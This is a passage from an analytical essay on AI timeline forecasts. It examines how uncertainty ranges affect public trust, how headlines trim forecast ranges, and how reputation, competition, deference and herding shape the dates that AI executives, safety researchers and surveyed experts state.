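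For numbers in the news, the most thorough test is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in all. In the first, some readers learned only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant in this experiment, but pooling all four showed a small negative effect. Giving a range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number. In a fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% about equally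 with and without the words "between 3.7% and 4.1%".

In the same experiments, putting "estimated" or "around" before a figure did not reduce trust, because readers did not notice any uncertainty. A forecaster who says "around 2030" may therefore keep the audience's trust without telling it anything about the spread of plausible dates.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, similarly found, using COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants, that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but leaves trust in its source unchanged. Averages can hide people who react badly, though. In studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of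 dishonesty and incompetence.

Price and Stone's students liked extreme probabilities, while the participants in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments were happy with 57%. The difference in feedback does not fully explain this, since Gaertig and Simmons got their result even when people knew nothing about an adviser's record. The kind of question may also matter. Most people know that a ball game is uncertain, so an adviser who is certain about the score looks foolish. Rude (2023) uses this idea to predict that people will find a single number more credible when they think the answer is knowable, and a range more credible when they think it depends on chance. People could see AI timelines either way. A reader who supposes that the head of an AI company has seen next year's models may think the date is knowable and want to hear it. The listener may matter too. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report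 in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

The public seems to tolerate numerical uncertainty better than forecasters fear, though this may not hold for very wide ranges. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate, and doubling it made little difference to trust. Kokotajlo's early-2026 interval for TED-AI, by contrast, ran from 2027 to after 2050. A reader might reasonably think that a forecaster with such a wide interval has nothing to tell them, and these experiments can't rule that out.

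### How a range loses its ends on the way to the reader

Some of the demand for a single date may come from the journalists who report forecasts to the public. Van der Bles and colleagues note that news reports commonly give figures without any uncertainty, and that journalists find scientific uncertainty hard to communicate and regularly choose to ignore it.

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years, which would be between late 2028 and late 2029. Hunt, in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, kept the range in the headline. The headline of 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives only the near end, "as early as 2028", and the article adds 2029. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within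 Three Years*, put the far end in the headline. The Chinese news site The Paper had the full range in its headline, but in the description attached to a reprint of its article, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), AGI may appear within two years, which is earlier than his range.

The editing distorted Hassabis's range only a little because it was just a year wide, but it would distort an interval as wide as Kokotajlo's far more.

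### What reputation and competition do to a forecast

Forecasters have reasons to give a date that differs from their best estimate, even before an editor trims it. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled two of these reasons in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Their subject was forecasts of things like economic growth, but the argument applies to any number, including a date.

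Everyone in the model shares a consensus estimate μ. The forecaster also has private evidence, which on its own points to s. Each has a precision, which is one divided by its variance: ν for the consensus and τ for the private evidence. An honest forecaster states the average of the two, weighted by precision:

h = μ + w(s − μ), where w = τ/(τ + ν)

Suppose the consensus is 2040, the private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally precise. Then w is one half and the honest forecast is 2035.

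Now suppose that the forecaster's career depends on seeming well informed. Once the outcome is known, employers will judge the forecaster by how close the private evidence came to it. They never see the evidence itself, but if they assume that the forecast is honest they can work backwards. From a forecast of 2035 they would infer evidence pointing to 2030. The forecaster doesn't want that, because 2030 isn't their best guess about when the event will happen. Their best guess is 2035, so they would like employers to think that their evidence pointed to 2035. Someone who really had such evidence would honestly have said 2037.5, halfway between it and the consensus. So the forecaster says 2037.5:

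m = μ + w²(s − μ)

Concern for reputation has pulled the forecast halfway back from the honest date to the consensus.

This works only if employers take the forecast at face value. If they understand the incentive, they will correct for it, and the forecaster will then have a reason to adjust again. No exact forecast is believable in that case, and the forecaster can credibly convey only something coarser, such as whether the private evidence points earlier or later than the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts made for such employers are imprecise but do not lean toward the consensus.

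A contest pushes forecasts the other way. Imagine a very large number of forecasters, each with independent evidence of the same quality, and a prize that goes entirely to whoever comes closest. A date near the consensus has a good chance of being nearly right, but many rivals will be there too. A forecaster therefore has to weigh the chance that the event falls on a given date against the number of competitors who would win with that same date, and this makes less crowded dates more attractive. When everyone reasons this way, each of them states

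m = μ + C(s − μ), where C = (√(τ² + 4τν) − τ)/2ν

C is always larger than w, so every forecaster overstates their difference from the consensus. In the example, C is about 0.62 and the stated date is 2033.8, more than a year before the forecaster's honest estimate. A forecaster whose evidence pointed to 2050 would exaggerate in the other direction, saying 2046.2 instead of 2045.

Economic forecasters show signs of this. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of American growth forecasts from a business newsletter. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual, but many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. How far they strayed varied by industry, which fits the theory that those whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest.

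Someone reading an AI timeline can apply these models by asking what the forecaster gains by being close to the crowd or far from it. An academic or a government adviser may lose more by giving an unusual date than a conventional one. A commentator with a newsletter has more to gain from standing out, and a very late date can achieve this as easily as an early one.

The formulas transfer less well to AGI because they assume that the event happens, that everybody agrees it has, and that someone then scores the forecasts. The scoring may be decades away, or may never happen because people can't agree on what counts as AGI. A bold date gets attention the week it is published, but any penalty for being wrong comes later or not at all. That should make exaggeration more tempting than it is for an economist whose growth forecast can be checked against official figures within a year. This extends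 Ottaviani and Sørensen's reasoning to a case they did not test. AI experts' forecasts are also so spread out that it can be hard to identify a consensus for a forecaster to exaggerate away from.

### A number beside the beliefs it came from

Pressure of this kind is hard to detect because the reader sees only the date the forecaster chose to state. Economists have an unusually good source in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. It asks respondents for a point prediction of economic growth and inflation, and also how probable they think various ranges are. Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams compared the two answers in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (2009).

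The probabilities cover ranges, so they limit where a forecaster's median can be without giving its exact value. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that growth will be below 2% and a 35% chance that it will be between 2% and 3%, the median must lie between 2% and 3%. A point prediction of 3.5% is too high to be the median. The researchers applied similar limits to the mean and the mode.

Most of the point predictions were consistent with the forecaster's own probability distribution. The inconsistent ones tended to be more favourable about the economy than the distribution was, with higher growth or lower inflation. Forecasters who gave a favourable number in one survey tended to do so again in the next. Engelberg and his co-authors recommended that surveys like this one replace point predictions with probabilities, which can be used to calculate a median and also show the spread that a median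 leaves out.

The lean toward good news is hard to apply to AI, because an early date is good news for an executive raising money and terrible news for somebody who thinks AGI would be dangerous. The more basic finding does carry over, which is that one person's point prediction and distribution can disagree within the same questionnaire. These were professionals answering a survey that does not publish their names next to their forecasts, so they were under less public pressure than an author with a book or a scenario to promote.

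Manski has argued for years that experts should resist this pressure. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticised analysts who give exact predictions that their evidence can't support. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost. In 2010 it told Congress that the health care reform then under debate would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the answer depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to a new system.

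A single number can be useful. Both parties in Congress accept the agency's number, so they can debate a bill without first arguing about its arithmetic. Politicians also ask for single numbers. Manski retells a story in which an economist offered Lyndon Johnson a likely range, and Johnson is supposed to have replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

Manski's answer starts from what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, under which a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. An analyst with weak data can make weak assumptions and report a wide range, or make strong assumptions and report a single number. The single number looks more informative only because of the stronger assumptions. AI timelines fit this description well. For example, any single date from the AI Futures Model depends on the value somebody chose for the one parameter that can move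 it by two decades. Two analysts who make different strong assumptions can give exact dates that contradict each other, and the listener can't tell that the data fit both.

Johnson's demand is not unreasonable if an official must write one number into a budget. But the number can come with a probability, as Kokotajlo's did in his Senate testimony. A number with a probability is still short enough for a hearing, and experiments by Gaertig and Simmons suggest that including the probability does the speaker little harm.

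### The dates that AI company leaders state

The leaders of AI companies face stronger pressures of this kind than most forecasters do. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, who all have more reason to choose a company if they expect its main product to transform the economy soon. They also ask governments for policies such as export controls or lighter regulation, and a date can make a request more urgent. Their listeners also assume that they know more than they can disclose.

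Between October 2024 and March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, several times put a date on "powerful AI," by which he meant, among other things, AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. His wording changed from one document to the next.

| Date | Document | Wording | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay | Could come "as early as 2026", though it could take much longer | An early possibility |
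| January 2025 | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | Something like a mode |
| February 2025 | Statement on the Paris AI Action Summit | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | An early possibility and a near-certain limit |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's recommendations to the White House | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | An expectation |

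The January essay and the February statement describe the system in slightly different words from the other two documents, but all four are about AI that outperforms nearly everybody at intellectual work. The February statement is the most informative because it gives an early date and a late one, with some idea of how likely each is. A reader could draw a rough distribution from it.

*Machines of Loving Grace* named 2026 as the early end of what was possible. Five months later, in March, Anthropic's submission to the government cited the essay for what the company expected. No journalist was involved in this change. Amodei may have become more confident in the meantime, as the January essay suggests, but a reader who followed the reference would have found a more cautious forecast than the one in the submission.

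The 2025 documents were also advocacy. The January essay argued that the United States should keep advanced chips away from China, the February statement criticized the Paris summit for a lack of urgency, and the March document recommended policies to the administration. All of these arguments are stronger if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty. The date may still be sincere, since somebody who expected powerful AI by 2027 would write the same documents.

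Hassabis has been moving the other way, from late dates to early ones. In May 2023 he said only that there would be "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023), which is too vague to be proved wrong. For a long time afterwards he put AGI at least five to ten years off, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. His statements in 2026 were more frequent and more exact. The January one comes from Fortune (2026) and the others from 澎湃新闻.

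| When | What Hassabis said about AGI | Calendar years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A 50% chance within the decade | By 2030, or by 2036 if he meant ten years |
| April 2026 | Very likely within the next five years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Only the January statement includes a probability. The October one gives two dates but not the probability that AGI will arrive between them. If this were an 80% interval, Hassabis would be remarkably sure, because the later date is only one and a half times as far away as the earlier one. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave 10% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder, and the later date was about nine times as far away as the earlier one, even though he is known for expecting AI to arrive quickly. Hassabis more likely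 meant the period he considers most probable, which leaves plenty of room for AGI to arrive later.

Part of the change between June and October came from the passing of four months. A forecaster whose view had not changed would have gone from "three to five years" to slightly less. In calendar dates, which remove this effect, the near end of the range moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty.

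The range also narrowed from five years wide to two and then to one. Most of this narrowing goes with the event getting closer, since a closer event should have a narrower range. The ratio between the ends of the range changed much less, with the far end going from 2 times as far away as the near end to 1.7 times and then to 1.5 times. That leaves little to be explained by competition like that in Moore's experiment, where advisers competing for buyers became increasingly precise.

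A change in his definition of AGI doesn't explain the shift either. In an earlier interview with Alex Kantrowitz, Hassabis described AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, and 澎湃新闻 reported the same definition in October 2026. If anything, he has made the standard more explicit. In February 2026, according to 程, he proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knows only pre-1901 science would have to work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries without help. A company leader who only wanted an early date could choose a much easier milestone.

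Hassabis does have money at stake, because he also runs Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs and raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. 澎湃新闻 gives the company's work as one of the reasons for his shorter timeline. His evidence is therefore hard to separate from his financial interest, since progress at the company would justify both the forecast and the investment. The timing makes it less likely that he shortened his forecast simply to raise money, because the company had raised it five months before he gave the new date.

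The incentives that all AI executives share can't explain the differences between their forecasts. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, while Amodei said AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Google had as much to gain from an imminent AGI as Anthropic did. The contest model would predict some spread of this kind, because rivals gain by standing apart, but honest disagreement would also produce it.

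Policy motives are just as ambiguous. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that rushing to regulate a technology people do not yet understand would almost inevitably produce bad rules, which he considers worse than none. A short timeline works against that position, since legislators who expect AGI by 2029 have a reason to hurry. If he mainly wanted to keep regulators away, he would have done better to keep saying five to ten years.

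Settling the question would take each leader's public date and the probabilities the same leader wrote down in private. Engelberg and his co-authors had similar paired evidence, but AI companies don't publish the private probabilities. Until they do, a reader can establish what a leader said, what the leader stood to gain, and whether the statement gave a probability, but not how far the stated date is from the one the leader believes.

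## How a community's expectations shift the dates its members state

Most people who state an AI timeline don't run a company and have little money at stake, but in some circles their dates are close to their colleagues' dates. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI. They asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing, and defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) gives the results for 59 people, with a median answer of 2033 and the middle half of answers between 2031 and 2036.

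The 59 answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. All of them would fit inside the 80% interval that Kokotajlo alone gave for TED-AI early that year, which ran from 2027 to after 2050. If people as unsure as Kokotajlo had each worked from separate evidence, their medians would probably have been much more scattered. Dates this close together suggest that the respondents were drawing on much the same evidence, or on one another.

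Several processes could produce such a cluster, and from outside they all look like agreement among experts. People who expect AI soon may be more likely to join the field (selection). Members may adopt the dates of others who know more (justified deference). They may move their stated dates towards the group's for reasons other than new evidence (herding). Or they may state a date to show listeners something about themselves, such as that they belong or take the danger seriously (signaling).

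### Who joins, and whom they follow

Selection can make early dates common in a field even if no one changes their mind. Suppose one in five people who could work on AI safety expects AGI within fifteen years, and these people are five times as likely to join the field as the rest. They will then make up 56% of it.

A gap between groups of AI experts fits this pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 42% of the AI experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. AI safety researchers mostly disagreed, averaging 1.86 on a scale where higher numbers mean more agreement, while academics and engineers averaged about 3. But people could also have changed their minds after they joined, and a single survey can't show which came first. The same question arises in philosophy. In the comments on the forum post *When reporting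 AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), one reader pointed out that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of respondents to the same survey overall. This could be because studying religion persuades people or because believers choose to study it.

titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 timelines model, raised selection in a comment on the summit survey. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to turn up at a summit on existential security. Another commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, had given them memos to read by prominent members of the same circle, and had then polled them. This complaint was mainly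 about the attendees' priorities, not their dates. An organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the commenter implied, because many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

Selection into a community is a good reason not to judge a date by how many members state it, but their arguments shouldn't be dismissed, since people may have joined because they found a good argument early.

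In the 2022 post, Clarke worried about deference. He suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state timelines had worked them out for themselves, and that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent when the knowledge behind them came from perhaps ten people. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two forums popular with people who worry about AI named the people they deferred to most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the forecast based on computation in nature. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. The next group included Kokotajlo and Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, whose views Clarke thought were highly correlated with hers.

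The survey probably understates deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people on the list were deferring to the more popular ones. He also thought that people with their own view might have been keener to respond, "because it's cool to say you have inside views". Another user suggested that the survey really showed whom people *claim* to defer to. The respondents were volunteers on two websites. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so the list of names is probably out of date.

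*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls deferring to others reasonable, especially for people who don't yet know much about AI. A reader of Clarke's 2022 post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had said so. He traced the claim back through a couple of them and found that their friends had heard it from Hassabis. AI reached the threshold about a year later, so they were right, but they may all have been repeating one person's opinion.

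Someone who wants to defer to a forecaster still has to choose which one. In *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026), a blogger says they half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around the timeline of whoever came up. The blogger dropped the idea after concluding that choosing an expert already takes judgement about the subject. For example, following superforecasters gives weight to track records, while following company leaders gives weight to inside information.

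### Counting the same evidence more than once

Deference causes trouble when listeners can't see it. Suppose that three forecasters and an outsider all start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI will arrive by 2035. Each forecaster then finds a separate piece of private evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. Each piece doubles the odds, so the three together raise them to 2 to 1, and the correct pooled belief is 67%.

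Now suppose the forecasters speak in turn, and each gives an all-things-considered view that takes account of what earlier speakers said.

| Speaker | What the speaker knows | Announcement | Evidence the outsider infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | One piece of evidence | 33% | 2 to 1 |
| Forecaster B | Two pieces | 50% | 4 to 1 |
| Forecaster C | Three pieces | 67% | 8 to 1 |

All three have reasoned correctly, and C's announcement is the right answer. But the outsider thinks each of them worked alone and multiplies their evidence together, getting 2 × 4 × 8 = 64. This turns odds of 1 to 4 into 16 to 1, or 94%. The calculation counts A's evidence three times and B's twice.

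The error exaggerates the group's view, whichever way it leans. If each piece of evidence had been 2 to 1 against AGI by 2035, the correct pooled belief would have been 3%, but the outsider would have reached 0.4%.

The remedy is for each forecaster to state an independent impression separately, meaning what they would believe from their own evidence alone. In the example, all three would say 33%. The outsider would infer evidence of 2 to 1 from each, multiply the three together and reach 67%. The all-things-considered view is still the better one to ask for when only one forecaster is available, because C's 67% is right and C's independent impression of 33% is much too low. Someone combining several forecasts should ask for the independent impressions.

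Clarke made a similar but less formal recommendation, that people should say how they reached their date. Someone might say that they thought for half an hour, put their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, or that they followed Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most. He also thought "I don't know who to defer to" was a perfectly good answer.

Independent impressions don't solve the problem of shared sources. If all three forecasters had read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence, and the correct pooled belief would be 33%. Each would state an independent impression of 33%, and the outsider would still get 67%. AI forecasters look at many of the same benchmarks and models, so this may be the more common situation.

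People also find it hard to keep the two views apart in their own heads. One of Clarke's readers observed that someone who hears "AI is N years away" with technical reasons may believe the reasons persuaded them when they mostly trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have given only one side's arguments.

Deference can lock a group into the wrong answer even when everybody in it is sensible. Suppose people start with no view either way and speak in turn, saying only "early" or "late". Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and anyone whose clue balances what they have heard goes with the clue. If the first two people both say "early", a third whose clue points to "late" should say "early" too, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their announcements add no information. If the truth is "late", the group will settle on "early"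 one time in five, however many people join it. A large group that pooled its clues would almost never be wrong.

Economists call this an information cascade. In an experiment, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt found that cascades developed consistently in the laboratory. Some began with misleading clues, and better clues later did not break them. A forecaster who gives only a year reveals more than one who says "early" or "late", but listeners still cannot tell how much the year reflects other people's views.

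### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a cluster of dates makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Selection | Members already gave early dates before they joined |
| Justified deference | Members move further towards someone better informed than towards someone who isn't |
| Herding | Members move towards the group even when it knows nothing they don't |
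| Signaling | Members give one date in public and another in private |

Another of Clarke's readers sketched an experiment that could test some of these predictions. Researchers would ask people how likely they thought some claim about AGI was, show them the probability given by someone else, such as an expert, a professor in a different field, or a layperson from inside or outside the community, and then ask again. People who changed their answers more for a lay insider than for an equally uninformed outsider would be herding. To test the rest of the predictions in the table, researchers could also have some participants answer anonymously and others under their names, and record newcomers' views before they join the community. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI timelines, so the existing evidence is indirect.

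In *AI Timelines and Human Psychology*, a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse said there was almost certainly some bandwagon effect in AI timelines and suggested adjusting them slightly later to allow for it. She doubted that it was the main cause of shorter timelines, because published machine-learning researchers had also moved their dates much earlier, from the 2060s to the 2040s as she remembered it. Many of these researchers are outside the circles where people discuss AGI, and some reportedly don't know what the letters stand for.

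This is decent evidence that something besides one community's fashion was involved. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of these researchers, and it was news to everyone. That shared news doesn't explain why the groups remain so far apart. The researchers' 2023 median for HLMI was 2047, while the summit attendees' median for AGI was 2033. The summit's milestone was easier and its survey came more than two years later, but selection or influence could also account for part of the difference.

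Forecasts also move together within the community. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast recorded that January, said that short timelines had spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that later that year forecasts had become even longer than they were before. He asked whether this was a change of mood or a response to research results. We can't tell from these shifts alone, because people who follow the same news will revise their dates in the same month whether or not they influence one another.

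Individual forecasters' reasons are more informative, and Lifland has published his. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed his medians for AGI since 2021 and briefly explained most of the changes.

| When | Lifland's median for AGI | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He discounted for people in AI and AI safety being "selected for short timelines" |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated AI progress on two benchmarks |
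| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and Cotra's own move to earlier dates |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets, but thinks it was partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines" |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the AI 2027 timelines model, and high scores on a test of AI research |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |

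The entry for mid-2024 is the most direct evidence available that a forecaster's community moved his date. Selection can't explain the change, because Lifland was already working in the field. Signaling is unlikely, because he was describing the date he believed. That leaves deference and herding, and his wording fits either. The people around him may have given him good arguments, or he may just have got used to their dates. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2027, was presumably one of those people, since Lifland was drafting AI 2027 with him by then. The evidence is still only Lifland's uncertain memory of a change he had made about eighteen months before.

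It also concerns only a small part of the total change. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved seven years earlier. Three of those years come from the entry that mentions the people he spent time with, and the other four from entries that cite a model or a test. Kokotajlo's median moved one year later over the same period, so the gap between them shrank from eleven years to three. Two people who spend a year building a model together and showing each other evidence ought to converge, though an outsider might see herding.

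The 2021 entry shows how hard it is to correct for selection. Lifland knew that his sources were selected for short timelines and discounted their views, but his own median has since moved more than twenty years earlier. By his current estimate, he should have given them more weight. A discount can adjust for the over-representation of early believers, but it can't show whether they are right.

A community may also affect how its members feel without changing the dates they state. In the forum discussion *Cutting AI safety down to size*, one contributor wrote that since moving into AI safety they had found it easy to become more scared and more convinced that doom was coming soon, because they thought about AI capabilities every day. This is one person's account, and it is more about risk than dates.

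### What experts think their colleagues believe

People can herd only towards what they think the group believes, and they may be wrong about that. The best measurement of this comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the chance that such minds would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of the other experts in their own group. Their pay depended partly on the accuracy of their guesses, so they had a reason to try.

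| Group | Participants | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI research and policy experts overestimated their colleagues' scepticism by 18 percentage points, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The digital minds researchers also overestimated their own colleagues' scepticism, but by an amount that chance could easily explain. The forecasters overestimated one another's confidence, though there were only seven of them.

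Caviola and Saad suggested several explanations for the pattern. Participants may have thought they had special insight, or that others were too conservative. Social or professional pressure may stop people from voicing short timelines, so everyone underestimates how common such timelines are. Or the survey may have attracted people with short timelines, and participants may not have allowed for this when they guessed.

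If pressure was the cause, herding in this group would have made forecasts later. An expert who privately believed 50% and wanted to fit in would have shifted their answer towards the 32% they imagined was the consensus. Each person who did so would have made that false impression more convincing to the next. Reputation models of economic forecasters assume that everyone knows the consensus, but these experts were wrong about it.

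The result may not apply to AGI dates. An AI researcher might have expected colleagues to agree about the pace of AI but to doubt that a computer could ever feel anything. The gap would then come from misjudging colleagues' philosophical views. Eighteen people's answers to one question on another subject are weak evidence of how AI forecasters see each other, and no later survey seems to have asked forecasters to guess one another's AGI dates.

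### Pressure towards early dates and late ones

There is other evidence that people are reluctant to sound alarmed. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an August 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, for fear of making themselves or their community look weird. They were giving 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their true numbers anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. The survey asked about the risk from AI, not its timing, but an early date could cause the same embarrassment.

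Grace (2021) discusses an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané in which smoke drifted into a room. Participants who were alone tended to report it, while groups of three tended to sit in the smoke for much longer. One explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, and then take one another's calm faces as a sign that all is well. Darley and Latané preferred the explanation that people who see others relaxed don't recognise the smoke as dangerous. The first explanation involves signaling and the second is closer to honest deference, but in both cases the group sits still. Unlike the participants, people can discuss AI for years, so the experiment suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is for AI.

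An institution that holds a late date may also make that date more respectable. Critics have argued over whether Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked and a large funder of AI safety, pushed the field towards a median of about thirty years around 2020. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone with some knowledge of the organisation's internal views agreed that thirty years was a fair summary of what it believed, but denied that it had set out to promote that figure. They recalled that, of its three main reports on the subject, one implied about thirty years, one considerably longer and one considerably shorter. An organisation enforcing a date would be very unlikely to have published all three, but people who wanted its money or its good opinion could still have been reluctant to give a figure far from thirty years.

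The wish to belong may also push members towards early dates. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's 2022 post, described "anti-deference", in which a community rejects a view because of who holds it. If Gary Marcus argues that current AI methods can't lead to AGI, people in AI safety who don't take him seriously may respond by believing in early AGI even more firmly. Miller thought the community might also be ignoring whole fields relevant to timelines, including cognitive science and the history of technology. In such a community, a late date could make a member sound like an opponent, while an early one could show that they understood the stakes. Miller offered this only as a possibility, and nobody seems to have tested whether AI safety researchers think better of colleagues with earlier dates.

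Accusations of hype, like those that followed AI 2027, push the other way. Hastings-Woodhouse worried that people would dismiss every warning about AI once a few dates had passed without incident, and she urged forecasters to go out of their way to signal uncertainty. Mostly because of this worry, she said, she didn't intend to put any more effort into the timelines question, though she leaned towards short timelines. If others have made the same choice, public dates come disproportionately from the people least bothered by accusations of hype.

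## Judging an expert survey

Someone who distrusts the AI safety community's dates can turn to the wider field of AI research, whose median date for HLMI in 2023 was 2047. That date comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts calculated it from the responses, and no respondent may have given it as an answer. The result depended on several choices, most of all the wording of the questions. One change of wording moved the date by 17 years and another by 69.

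### The people who answered

For the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They contacted around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied, or about 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey took respondents about a quarter of an hour, and AI Impacts offered them $50.

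One reader of an AI Impacts post about the results doubted the value of a survey with such a low response rate. The reader argued that many researchers aren't worried about AI, so they may never have opened it. AI Impacts replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else.

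That last test is reassuring about the risk answers but doesn't cover the dates. The best evidence on the dates is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier and were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. A complete set of replies might therefore have given a slightly earlier date, rather than the later one a reader might worry about.

Whom a survey invites can matter more than who replies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another survey, whose respondents were mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. These are percentages of people, whereas the 50% attached to 2047 is a probability, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, 2030 and 2047 are 17 years apart, and a headline could describe either group as AI experts.

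### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on the cumulative curve F. To estimate the same person's answers for other years, Grace and her colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to these points. Like the lognormal, it has a long right tail. Two numbers determine the curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three.

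Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of the fitted gamma curves matched two of a person's three answers but missed the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This happened because the rule for choosing the best curve penalised the squared difference between probabilities, so turning a 90% into a near-certainty counted as no worse than turning a 50% into a 60%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined result hardly changed, so the poor fits misrepresent some individuals but have little effect on the headline date.

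Combining the curves has a larger effect. Averaging people's years would be misleading, because a few people enter enormous numbers. When AI Impacts asked in how many years there would be a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years and the average was about 457,000. Grace and her colleagues instead averaged the probabilities that the curves gave for each year. No probability can exceed 100%, so one person can't distort this average much, but a confident minority can still raise it a lot. Asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years, the median respondent said 2% and the average was 12.3%. In later years sceptics lower the average, because most curves eventually treat FAOL as nearly certain while some stay near zero.

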